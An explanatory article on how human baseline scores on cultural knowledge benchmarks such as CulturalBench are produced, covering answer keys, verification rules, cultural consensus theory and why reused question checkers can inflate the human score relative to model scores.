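# Human baselines on cultural knowledge tests and how to compare them with model scores

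## What a cultural knowledge test measures and where its human score comes from

A cultural knowledge test is a set of questions about the customs, food, etiquette and social norms of particular places. Researchers use these tests to find out how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots, know everyday life in places such as Peru or Bangladesh, and whether they know some places better than others. They often also report a human baseline, which is the score people get on the test, for comparison with the model's score. Researchers can produce this baseline in several ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same people and the same questions, although readers tend to treat it as a fixed mark that a model either reaches or misses.

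The tests also differ in how they define culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 of them into four categories: knowledge (facts and traditions a person can recall), preference (attitudes a group shares), dynamics (how people act out meanings in a given situation) and bias (the stereotypes in a model's output). They argue that most of the prominent tests treat culture as knowledge or preference, and the tests discussed here are of those two kinds.

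### Who can say that the answer is right?

CulturalBench is a test of 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. One example in *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a question about what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats. The options include a book, and the correct answer is tissue. Singapore's hawker centres are food halls with shared tables, and diners may leave a packet of tissues on a table to hold a place while they queue for food. Singaporeans call this "choping".

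Other sources do not fully agree with the test's answer that people "usually" reserve a place with a packet of tissue paper. Wiktionary's entry *chope* has "sometimes" instead, and quotes a 2022 book whose author also mentions bags. In May 2026, a photograph in Mothership's *Diners chope over 20 seats at Punggol Coast Hawker Centre* (2026) showed six tables held with packets of water, and readers argued over whether anyone should do that at lunchtime. The pollster Milieu Insight's page *"Chope" Culture in Singapore* (2024) covers whether people approve of the custom, and people over 45 opposed it more often than people under 30.

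Tissue is still the best of the options, but "usually" is a claim about frequency, which somebody could check by walking round hawker centres and counting what lies on the tables. Any regular diner can explain what a packet on a table means, but Singaporeans disagree about whether choping is good manners. A one-line test question seldom makes clear whether it is about frequency, meaning or manners, and a person answering from memory may not separate them either.

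### Three sources of an answer key

The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct. Test makers usually take it from reference works, votes by members of the culture, or survey averages.

CultureAtlas takes its answer key from a reference work. It covers the norms of 193 countries and draws mainly on English-language Wikipedia, as Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *BLEND*. Anyone can look up the answers in such a key, and an encyclopedia can be right where most people are wrong. But its coverage is limited, because few people write down everyday details such as what is typically found in a backyard (an example from Myung and colleagues), and the people who write online don't represent the whole country. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the users of Reddit, X and Wikipedia as mostly Western, male, urban and digitally literate. Language models may also have trained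 on the pages that supply the key, which would give them an advantage over people who know a place only from living there.

Some answer keys come from votes by local people instead of written sources. CulturalBench asked five people from each country or region to tick the options they thought correct, and kept a question only if at least four of them agreed on an answer. This produces a consensus key, an answer key built from what most of the consulted people said. BLEND, by Myung and colleagues, also asked five local people, but had each of them write one to three short answers, without options to choose from, to questions such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Other locals then removed invalid answers, merged variants ("go to bed" and "sleep") and counted the votes. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer on the resulting list, so an answer that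 only one of the five people gave is accepted in BLEND but would fail in CulturalBench.

With a consensus key, "correct" means "what most of those asked said". This is reasonable for many customs. A packet of tissues reserves a seat because diners treat it as doing so, and there is no further fact behind their agreement. Other questions in CulturalBench have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the age at which people commonly get married in Germany, which is in registry office records, and what South Korean men can do in place of military service, which is a matter of law. A vote on such questions is an estimate, and four people out of five can share the same mistake. The key would not reveal that mistake because it contains only their votes.

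AlKhamissi and colleagues object to voting for a different reason. When a test maker treats the majority answer as the truth, people who follow another norm are marked wrong, and a handful of annotators represent every class, generation and religion in a country. This matters little for questions about what is on a table, but a good deal for questions about whether a diner should have put it there. Chiu and colleagues partly addressed the objection by letting annotators choose more than one option, so that both chopsticks and spoons can be correct for China. This allows a second common answer but not a minority one. Consensus theory, a method from anthropology, sets out when agreement among people is good evidence of shared knowledge.

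Survey averages suit questions of degree, such as how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview or read in church. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States, each of whom judged 50 out of 555 such scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and their mean is the answer key. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a larger survey of the same type, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, made by placing 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Its answer key has a separate mean for every scenario in every society.

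This kind of test scores each answer by its distance from the society's mean rating. If the mean for a scenario is 6.4 and a person rates it 8, the error is 1.6. A person's mean absolute error is the average of these distances over all the scenarios they rated, and lower is better. The mean can be a rating that nobody gave. If half of a society rates a behaviour 1 and the other half rates it 8, the mean is 4.5, so every member has an error of 3.5, while a model that answers 4.5 has an error of zero. Strimling and colleagues also gave the models different instructions, asking them to predict the average, whereas the people had given their own ratings. They defend the comparison by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared norm.

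### The people, the rules and the guessing

The annotator pool is the group of people from whom researchers recruit question checkers or test takers. For CulturalBench, the pool was people registered with Prolific, a website that pays study participants, who held the right nationality and had mainly lived in the place before age 18. "Singaporeans" in such a test therefore means Singaporeans who have a Prolific account and are willing to answer a questionnaire in English. The verification rule is the condition a question must meet to stay in the test, such as agreement by four of five annotators. A fresh respondent is a person from the culture who did not help write or check the questions. Someone who did help will look more accurate on the test because they helped decide which answers count as mistakes.

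The chance score is the score expected from pure guessing. With four options and one correct answer, it is 25%. CulturalBench also has a harder version, which turns each question into four separate true-or-false judgements and gives credit only when all four are right. If each judgement is an independent coin toss, the chance score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. But a person who sees the options side by side and knows that exactly one is true can pick it at random and mark the rest false, which raises the chance score to 25%.

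Guessing also affects scores well above chance. Someone who knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test will score 70% on average if they must answer every question, because they will guess about a quarter of the remaining 40% correctly. If they can answer "I do not know" and do so whenever they don't know, they will score 60%. Chiu and colleagues gave their annotators this option to discourage guessing, but told the models that they had to choose an answer.

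### Four different "human" scores

Once the people, questions and key are settled, someone still has to combine a table of individual answers into one number. For example, five villagers might take a test of ten true-or-false statements about their village's customs, with a key from an outside source such as parish records. E is a folklorist who has studied the village, and the other four have only lived there. A tick marks an answer that agrees with the key.

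| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 80% |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| E (expert) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |

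The average individual scores 64%, the expert 70%, the best individual 80% and the panel, voting on each statement, 90%. A researcher could report any of the four as "human performance". A model with eight correct answers, or 80%, would score higher than the average individual and the expert, the same as the best individual, and lower than the panel.

The panel scores higher than any of its members because their mistakes mostly fall on different statements, where the others outvote them. It gets statement 10 wrong because four people share an error and only the folklorist answers correctly. The best individual's score tends to rise with the number of people tested, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Experts do not always get the top score; E, for example, made three mistakes.

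If the villagers' own vote replaces the parish records as the answer key, only the answer to statement 10 changes. The panel's score becomes 100%, because the panel is now being compared with itself. The average rises from 64% to 70%, and the folklorist's score drops from 70% to 60% because the new key marks as wrong the one answer that nobody else knew. If at least four of the five must also agree on a statement for it to be kept, statements 5 to 9 are removed, but statement 10 stays with the wrong answer in the key. The average on the five remaining statements is 80%, 16 points higher than the original average, even though the villagers know no more than they did before.

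Published tests have used the same name for human scores calculated in several of these ways. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced how the human scores on older tests of English were calculated. Test makers averaged individuals' scores for a task on the meanings of words in context, but used the majority vote of five people for a task on whether one sentence follows from another. For an early version of the reading test SQuAD, they scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers. Declerck and colleagues want test makers to document the annotator pool, including nationality, languages and pay, and to release every individual's answers so that others can calculate the best score, the worst and the gap between them.

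*BetterBench* (2024), a set of guidelines for AI testing, recommends that benchmark makers explain how they measured human performance and whether the people were an average group or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for model evaluations, requires a measure of uncertainty for the human figure, and a reason if that figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. Uncertainty matters when panels are this small. If the five villagers were a random draw from their village, the usual 95% interval around their average of 64% would run from about 50% to 78%, which is wide enough to hide most of the differences people read into such comparisons.

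The human score on a cultural knowledge test can depend on who took the test, the rule for accepting questions, and how the answers were combined. A reader has to know how these affected the score before interpreting the gap between it and a model's score, whichever is higher.

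## Consensus theory: estimating knowledge without an outside answer key

Anthropologists who study a group's beliefs often have no answer key. A researcher who asks people in a Guatemalan town which diseases are contagious wants to know what the town believes, so a medical textbook can't serve as the key, and the townspeople don't all agree. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to use people's answers alone to estimate the group's shared answers and how much of them each person knows. Anthropologists call this method cultural consensus theory.

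Consensus theory rests on the idea that people who know a subject agree with each other. If tennis players and non-players fill in a questionnaire about tennis, the players' answers will mostly match because they draw on the same knowledge, while the non-players' guesses will vary. Romney and colleagues cite the anthropologist J. S. Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. When he asked again, those who had agreed most with other people were also the most consistent with their own earlier answers, as one would expect if they knew the plants.

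### From matching answers to competence

The theory rests on three assumptions. Every question has one correct answer, shared by everyone in the group. People answer independently, so their answers match only through knowledge or luck. And a given person is equally likely to know the answer to any question, as if all the questions were equally hard. That probability is the person's cultural competence, D. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm.

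Someone who does not know an answer guesses among the L options and is right one time in L. If D is a person's competence, meaning the share of answers they know, their probability of answering correctly is D + (1 − D)/L. Someone who knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test therefore scores 70% on average. Comparing a person's competence with a model's accuracy requires correcting the model's accuracy for guessing too.

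Researchers can count how often two people's answers match without having an answer key. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, in which case their answers match. Otherwise, at least one of them is guessing, and their answers match with probability 1/L, where L is the number of answer choices. The match rate M is therefore D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L. Solving for the product gives D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1), which is the match rate corrected for guessing.

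Suppose Ana, Luis and Rosa take a test with four options per question. Ana and Luis give the same answer to 79% of the questions, Ana and Rosa to 72.25%, and Luis and Rosa to 67%. The formula turns these into corrected match rates of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Each corrected rate is the product of two people's competences, so multiplying Ana's two rates and dividing by the third cancels Luis's and Rosa's competences and leaves the square of hers: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, Luis's is 0.72/0.9, or 0.8, and Rosa's is 0.63/0.9, or 0.7.

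The method needs at least three people, because two people form only one pair, and one equation cannot give two competences. Larger groups give more equations than there are competences to estimate. Forty-one people form 820 pairs, and no set of competences will fit all 820 equations exactly, so software searches for the set that fits most closely.

The competences then determine how much each person's answer counts towards the consensus key. Ana picks the correct option with probability 0.925 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.025, so her answer favours the option she picks over any other by 37 to 1. The ratio is 17 to 1 for Luis and about 10 to 1 for Rosa. If Luis and Rosa choose one option and Ana another, the product of their ratios is about 176, compared with Ana's 37, and the option Luis and Rosa chose has about an 82% chance of being correct.

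The same arithmetic shows why test makers can get useful answers from small panels. If five people each know only half the answers, and four of them choose the same one of four options, that option is correct with a probability of about 99%. This figure depends heavily on the five people answering independently. If the four had all copied one person, their votes would count as one, and their option and the fifth person's would be equally likely to be correct.

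### Checking the method against known answers

Romney and colleagues tried the method on a quiz whose answers they knew. They gave 40 true-or-false statements of general knowledge to 41 students in a student union, estimated each student's competence only from how the students' answers matched, and compared the estimate with the student's real score, corrected for guessing. The correlation was 0.93. It was 0.978 in a university examination with 60 students and 0.89 in another with 35.

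The method also recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 statements. The exception was the statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, which the consensus key marked as true because most of the students believed it. (It was Kirk Douglas.) Their shared mistake probably helped to push the average competence estimated from matches, 0.54, above the 0.49 calculated from the real answers. Romney and colleagues conceded that no one can completely rule out such errors.

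With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the method still classified 37 statements correctly. All three mistakes were on statements where the four had split evenly. The number of people a researcher needs depends mostly on how much those people know. To classify 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence, Romney and colleagues calculated a minimum of nine people if the average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. They described these numbers as a rough guide.

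A group's majority vote can also be accurate even when its members agree too little for the method to estimate what they know. The five villagers in the earlier example voted correctly on nine of ten statements, but their ten pairs matched on exactly half of the statements on average, the same as with coin tosses. A researcher without the parish records would have no grounds for trusting that vote. Ten questions are also too few to distinguish people's competence with any confidence. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) describes a test of whether the people in a data set really differ in competence, with cut-offs for various kinds of data sets.

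### Is there one consensus?

The formulas give competence estimates even when the group has no shared answers, so researchers first have to check that shared answers exist. They use factor analysis to look for one number per person such that multiplying any two people's numbers reproduces their corrected match rate. These numbers make up the first factor, and each person's number is their loading. Further factors capture the remaining structure, and each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern in the match rates it accounts for. If everyone draws on one set of answers, the first eigenvalue should be far larger than the rest.

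*Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, a study of 135 birth attendants and other women, applies the two usual checks. The first eigenvalue should be more than three times the second, and every loading should be positive, since a negative loading means that the person tends to give the opposite answers. In the student quiz, the first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second was 2.71, a ratio of about five.

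In *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, Ng and Cauchi (2026) applied these checks to lists of favourite, traditional and frequently eaten foods from 399 adults in the Pacific island state. The interviewers deliberately did not define "traditional", so the analysis also tested whether people meant the same thing by it. The ratios for the three lists were between 6.82 and 8.05, and average competence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Town dwellers agreed more than rural people on all three lists, although both groups passed. Groups can pass and still differ on particular foods. Among traditional foods, imported rice was prominent for rural people but not for town dwellers.

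In the Guatemalan data, the consensus model clearly fit one set of answers but not another. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the loadings were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had treated such beliefs as part of Latin American culture.

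Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. Their method looks for the number of groups that best explains the answers, and it found two. The groups agreed about the treatment of 13 diseases. For the other 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. Some of that contrast arises because Mueller and Veinott selected the diseases on which the groups disagreed. But they did not use the contagion answers to form the groups, so the strong link with contagion is still evidence of two opposed rules.

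A failed check can therefore mean that people have no shared view, that they have several, or that the questions do not belong together. A large first factor is not enough to show a single shared view. Mueller and Veinott analysed 19 votes in the United States Senate on matters of interest to trade unions and found a first factor 25 times as large as the second. But more than half of the senators had negative loadings, because the factor reflected the division between Democrats and Republicans. Later versions of the theory, which Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) review, can estimate cultural membership, the difficulty of each question and people's response biases.

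This matters for a cultural knowledge test whenever the answer treated as correct for a country is the view of its larger group. If one person in a vote of five disagrees, researchers cannot tell from the vote whether that person was mistaken or belonged to a group with a different custom, but they can tell from more people's answers to many related questions.

### Language models and the World Values Survey

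In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to compare language models with people. Their human answers came from the World Values Survey, which covers people's social, political, economic, religious and cultural values. They chose 10 countries and 12 domains, such as corruption, migration and religion. Five of the countries are ethnically fairly uniform (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five are more diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States).

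Ten models answered the questions in the role of someone from each country. Each model was given six different wordings of the instructions, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and versions of Llama and Qwen. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would score.

Pothugunta and Lalor report three measures. Competence is a person's or model's absolute loading on the first factor, divided by a value near the top of the range so that most scores fall between 0 and 1. They analysed people and models together for this measure, but estimated separate human and model consensuses for the other two. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding to the nearest point on the survey's scale. The difference in explained variance is the share of variance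 that the first factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among the people. A positive value means that the models agree with one another more than the people do.

| Domain | Countries | Consensus consistency | Difference in explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | More uniform | 0.88 | +0.121 |
| Corruption | More diverse | 0.80 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | More uniform | 0.80 | +0.176 |
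| Religious values | More diverse | 1.00 | +0.167 |
| Happiness and well-being | More uniform | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| Happiness and well-being | More diverse | 0.44 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as the people but varied less, which Pothugunta and Lalor call "consensus inflation". On happiness, the models' consensus answers usually differed from the human ones, and in the more uniform countries the models agreed with each other much less than the people did. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other but matched the human consensus on only 48% of questions in the more uniform countries and 36% in the more diverse ones.

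The questions make some of these figures less impressive. Pothugunta and Lalor list five questions on corruption, each about how many people in a group, such as local authorities or journalists, are involved. The answers run from 1 (none of them) to 4 (all of them). Many national averages are likely to round to 2 or 3, so a model that always answered 3 could match quite often without using any information about the country. With only five questions, a table of correlations can also have at most four factors, so the first must explain at least 25% of the variance, even if everyone answers at random.

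The questions listed under "happiness" are about hardship. Respondents reported how often in the past year they or their families had gone without enough food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or had felt unsafe from crime at home. These questions have no shared correct answer, and whether a Greek family went hungry doesn't show how well its members know Greek culture. People had higher competence than the models in this domain, and Pothugunta and Lalor suggest that lived experience is hard for models to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that many families in the same country had similar years, while the models had to make up their answers.

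### When competence means knowledge

Pothugunta and Lalor warn that higher competence means closer agreement with the majority pattern and should not be read as better cultural knowledge. The warning is right for their data, mainly because the survey records values and beliefs much more than factual knowledge, and people answer for themselves. An atheist in a devout country may know exactly what the neighbours believe and still score low on religious values by answering honestly. The corruption questions concern facts, but most respondents cannot observe them. If the public overestimates how many officials take bribes, a model that gave the true number would get a lower competence score. Romney and colleagues excluded personal preferences from the theory and said that such data needed other models.

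Pothugunta and Lalor's way of calculating competence also makes it a less direct measure of knowledge. In the original theory, a competence of 0.8 means that a person knows 80% of the answers. Their score doesn't mean this, because it is relative to the other people and models in the same analysis. They also measure agreement by correlation, so two people agree perfectly if they rank the institutions in the same order, even if one thinks that few officials are corrupt and the other thinks that most are. And because they drop the sign of the loading, someone who consistently contradicts the majority can appear highly competent, so both parties in the Senate example would get high scores.

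Competence and knowledge coincide under the right conditions. The student quiz met these almost perfectly because each statement had one correct answer, the students answered separately, and the majority was wrong only about Spartacus. Many questions about customs, such as what a packet of tissues on a Singaporean table means, also meet them. The quiz result doesn't show that competence matches knowledge for beliefs, but Romney and colleagues cite some evidence from a study in Mexico. Curers, who would be expected to know more about disease, agreed with each other more than other women did.

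Changing the question can also turn a measure of opinion into a measure of knowledge. "How important is religion to you?" has a different answer for each person, but "What would most people here say?" has one that a survey can supply, and the atheist can get it right. Pothugunta and Lalor's models had a task closer to the second question, while the people they were compared with had answered the first. (The same mismatch arises when models predict survey averages.)

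### Adding model answers to the consensus

Language models' answers cost little to collect, so a test maker might add them to those of a few people before estimating the key. This creates a serious problem because the method assumes that informants answer independently. Suppose that the informants are a person with a competence of 0.8 and two copies of a model with a competence of 0.5, and that the copies always give identical answers. The copies' corrected match rate with each other is 1, and each copy's rate with the person is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The formula that gave Ana's competence now gives each copy 1 × 0.4 / 0.4, or 1, and gives the person 0.4, half the true value. The consensus key becomes a list of the model's answers, including its mistakes.

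Different models give answers that are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, and do so more when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

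Models also agree with each other more than people do on questions of judgement. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), human raters and nine models assessed online comments on ten scales, and the models were more consistent on nine of the scales. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, found that combining leading commercial models with openly available ones gave more independent information than the other combinations tested. Mixing developers may therefore help a little, but it does not make the models equivalent to separate members of a culture.

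Dependent answers easily pass the usual checks for a single consensus. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), one model played four people from the same country and chose sides in 310 dilemmas. The panels passed the three-to-one check in all 20 countries, with median ratios of 23.3 and 22.2 for the two models tested, while no list in the Kiribati study had a ratio much above 8. The high ratios show that the four characters gave compatible answers, but one model wrote all of them, and they would be just as consistent if the model misrepresented the country.

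Model answers can be unstable as well as alike. Nguyen (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared a dozen models with 88 countries on a map of cultural values and found that a model's position was often indistinguishable from noise. Changing only the tone of the instructions could move a model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Pothugunta and Lalor found that the wording of their instructions mattered less than the domain and the type of country. Either way, one model's answers to six wordings are repeated measurements of that model, and treating them as answers from six informants counts its view six times.

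Including the models' answers probably had little effect on the key in Pothugunta and Lalor's joint analysis. The World Values Survey aims for an effective sample of 1,200 people in each country of more than two million, so the 60 sets of model answers would be about 5% of the total, or somewhat more after people with missing answers are removed. If there were only ten people, the model answers would largely determine the key used to score them. A test maker can avoid this by estimating the key from people's answers alone and then scoring the models against it, as Pothugunta and Lalor did for consensus consistency. When the panel is small, each person should also be scored against a key built without their own answers, or the human scores should come from new respondents.

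## Human scores taken from the people who checked the questions

A human baseline is easiest to trust when the people who took the test did not help make its answer key. In CulturalBench, they probably did. Chiu and colleagues report a human score of 92.4% and compare it with model scores of 28.7% to 61.5% on the harder form of the test. Much of that gap depends on how questions were chosen for the test and on what people and models were each asked to do.

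### How a question got into CulturalBench

The questions came from a procedure modelled on red-teaming, which in AI research means searching for inputs that make a system fail. People used an AI system to help them write multiple-choice questions about a culture. The questions were meant to be hard for models, but not all of them were. For example, one in the first version asks which language people mostly speak in Japan.

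Five local people then checked each question, and it stayed in the test only if at least four of them agreed. They could tick one or more options, reply "I do not know", or reject a bad question by saying that no option was correct.

The four-of-five rule removed a large share of the writers' questions. The first version of CulturalBench kept 1,227 of 2,486 questions, or 49%. The later version kept 1,696 of more than 3,000, which is less than 57%.

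The human score is 92.6% in the first version and 92.4% in the later one. Apart from a second check with Welsh residents, Chiu and colleagues do not describe anyone other than the checkers answering the finished questions. The score therefore most likely comes from the checkers' own answers, marked against the key that their votes had produced. This inference cannot be confirmed from the first version's data file, which does not include individual answers.

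### What 92.4% means if the checkers marked themselves

Suppose the inference is right. A question with one correct answer is in the test because at least four of the five checkers chose that answer, so they average either 80% or 100% on it. They therefore cannot average less than 80% on a test made of such questions, however little they know.

The reported 92.4% is 12.4 points above the 80% floor, out of a possible 20, so the checkers must have been unanimous on 62% of the questions and split four to one on the other 38%. (For the first version, which reported 92.6%, the unanimous share would be 63%.) This kind of score measures how often five people were unanimous on questions that had already passed a test of agreement. It is a much weaker measure of how many of the answers a typical person from the country knows.

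In an extreme case, five people who know nothing about a country answer questions on it by picking one of four options at random. At least four of them will pick the same option on one question in 16. If they start with 3,200 questions, about 200 will pass the check, and the five will score 81% on those 200. A sixth person who also guesses will score 25%. CulturalBench's checkers obviously knew far more than this, and about half of the questions passed, but a human score in the eighties would have been almost guaranteed.

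When a question has several correct answers, the lowest possible human score can be below 80%. Suppose that five checkers vote on each option separately, and for China four tick chopsticks and four tick spoons. If different people left out chopsticks and spoons, only three of the five gave the complete answer, and the average is 60%. The average also depends on how the researchers treat "I do not know". When one checker gives that reply and the other four agree on an answer, the average is 80% if the researchers count the reply as an error and 100% if they leave it out.

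### Selecting questions and reusing the checkers

An agreement rule can raise the human score in two ways. It removes questions that people disagree about, which makes the test easier for everyone from that culture. If the human score comes from the checkers' own answers, the rule also removes the questions on which those five people did badly.

A worked example can separate these effects. Suppose that writers produce 1,000 questions. For 500 of them, the well-known ones, 90% of people in the country give the intended answer. For the other 500, the disputed ones, 50% do. Five checkers answer independently of each other, and a question stays if at least four of them give the intended answer. (The example ignores cases where four people agree on a wrong option.)

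A well-known question passes if at least four of the five checkers get it right. The probability of this is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 for exactly four plus 0.9⁵ for all five, or 92%. The same calculation for a disputed question gives 19%.

| | Written | Kept | Fresh respondents' score on kept questions | Checkers' score on kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 500 | 459 | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| Disputed | 500 | 94 | 50.0% | 83.3% |
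| All | 1,000 | 553 | 83.2% | 91.2% |

Fresh respondents would score 70% on all 1,000 questions and 83.2% on the 553 that remain after most of the disputed ones are removed. Selecting questions therefore raises the human score by 13.2 points. The checkers score 91.2% on the same 553 questions, so using their scores as the human baseline adds another 8 points.

The disputed questions show where those 8 points come from. A panel of five will usually include two or three people who know the answer to a disputed question, so the question fails the check. It stays in the test only when four or five of them happen to know the answer. The 94 disputed questions left in the test are therefore ones that more people than usual on this panel could answer, and a new panel will score lower on them.

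Changing the verification rule changes both effects, although nobody in the example knows any more or less than before.

| Rule | Questions kept | Fresh respondents | Checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| At least three of five | 746 | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| At least four of five | 553 | 83.2% | 91.2% |
| All five | 311 | 88.0% | 100% |

A model that gets 75% of the well-known questions and 75% of the disputed ones right would be 5 points ahead of the average person on the full 1,000 questions. Under the four-of-five rule, it would be 8 points behind fresh respondents and 16 points behind the checkers. Its own score would still be 75%, because the rule selects questions by what people know and this model's mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes. Real models probably score somewhat higher under the rule, since customs that everyone in a country agrees on are likely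 to be better documented. Red-teaming lowers their scores, however, because it favours questions that models get wrong.

### How large is the effect in CulturalBench?

The example's numbers are invented, but CulturalBench's score sets a limit on what fresh respondents could achieve, again provided that the checkers marked themselves and that each question had one correct answer. The limit can be found by treating each checker in turn as the fresh respondent, holding back that person's answer and counting the question only if the other four all agree.

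If 100 questions from the test include 62 that are unanimous and 38 that are split four to one, each unanimous question gives five of these comparisons, one for each person held back, and all five are matches. Each split question gives only one comparison, because the other four people agree only when the dissenter is held back. That comparison is never a match. The total is 310 matches in 348 comparisons, or 89.1%.

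Questions on which all four people agree are generally easier than questions on which at least four of five people must agree. A new respondent from the same annotator pool could therefore expect to score at most about 89.1% on CulturalBench, and reusing the checkers as respondents raises the human score by at least 3.3 points.

The checkers' advantage over fresh respondents could be much larger, because the published totals fit both of the following cases equally well. Suppose 45% of the draft questions were so badly written that they had no chance of passing, and 89% of people would give the intended answer to any of the others. About half of the drafts would survive, the checkers would score 92.4%, and fresh respondents would score 89%. Now suppose instead that everyone knows the answer to 26% of the drafts, and 60% of people know the answer to any of the rest. About half of the drafts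 would still survive and the checkers would still score 92.4%, but fresh respondents would score only 80%.

This matters most for the multiple-choice form of the test, where the models came close to the human score. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, got 89.6%, 2.8 points below the human score. That gap is probably not due to sampling error, which is only about 1.5 points in either direction for o1's score on about 1,700 questions, but it is smaller than the smallest plausible effect of reusing the checkers. If the human score did come from people who had checked the questions, someone new to them would have done about as well as o1 or worse, and the published human lead is no evidence that people know more of these answers.

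### Why filter at all?

Test makers have good reason to discard draft questions that have no correct option, have a second correct option the writer missed, or are too vague to answer. Knowledge doesn't help people answer these questions, so the 70% that people score on all 1,000 questions in the example may understate what they know about their own country. By that argument, the better baseline is the 83.2% that fresh respondents score on the kept questions.

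Whether the 13 points from selection correct or distort the human score depends on why people disagreed. Removing a confusing question makes the score more accurate, but removing a clear one hides real differences in what people know or which customs they follow. Test makers could partly tell these cases apart by publishing the rejected questions with their votes. Many replies of "no correct option" would suggest a faulty question, and many replies of "I do not know" would suggest a hard one. The need to remove confusing questions does not justify the 8 points from reuse, which a test maker can avoid by asking new people.

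Checking for agreement does not catch every faulty question either. One question in the first version is about what is "not an uncommon aspect" in Nigeria, which literally means a common one. The key marks an emphasis on community and collective responsibility as wrong and celebrating Thanksgiving as right. This makes more sense if the checkers overlooked the double negative and looked for something uncommon. In that case, they would get full marks for misreading the question, and a model that read it correctly would be marked wrong.

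### One human score for two forms of the test

Models score much lower on the harder form, which asks for four true-or-false judgements per question, than on the multiple-choice form. o1 fell from 89.6% to about 61%, and in the first version of the test GPT-4o fell by 27.3 points to 61.5%. The human figure was 92.4% in both comparisons, so people led o1 by about 3 points on the multiple-choice form and 31 on the harder one, although the questions and o1's knowledge were the same.

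The people's task fell between these two. They saw all four options together, as models do on the multiple-choice form, but they could accept more than one, as models can on the harder form. Seeing the options together helps a good deal with questions about what is typical. One question asks how Moroccans typically greet people they know on the street. The correct answer is by saying "peace be upon you", and the wrong ones are saying "hello", hugging and giving a casual nod. Anyone who knows Morocco will choose the correct answer when they see all four. But someone asked only whether a casual nod is a typical greeting could reasonably say yes, and would then get the whole question wrong even if their other three judgements were right.

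A Vietnamese question has the same difficulty. It asks for a favourite dish to go with rice at a family dinner, and the answer key marks stir-fried vegetables as correct and fish sauce as incorrect. Fish sauce is plainly a condiment rather than a dish when compared with the vegetables, but it might seem acceptable when judged alone because many Vietnamese families eat it with rice.

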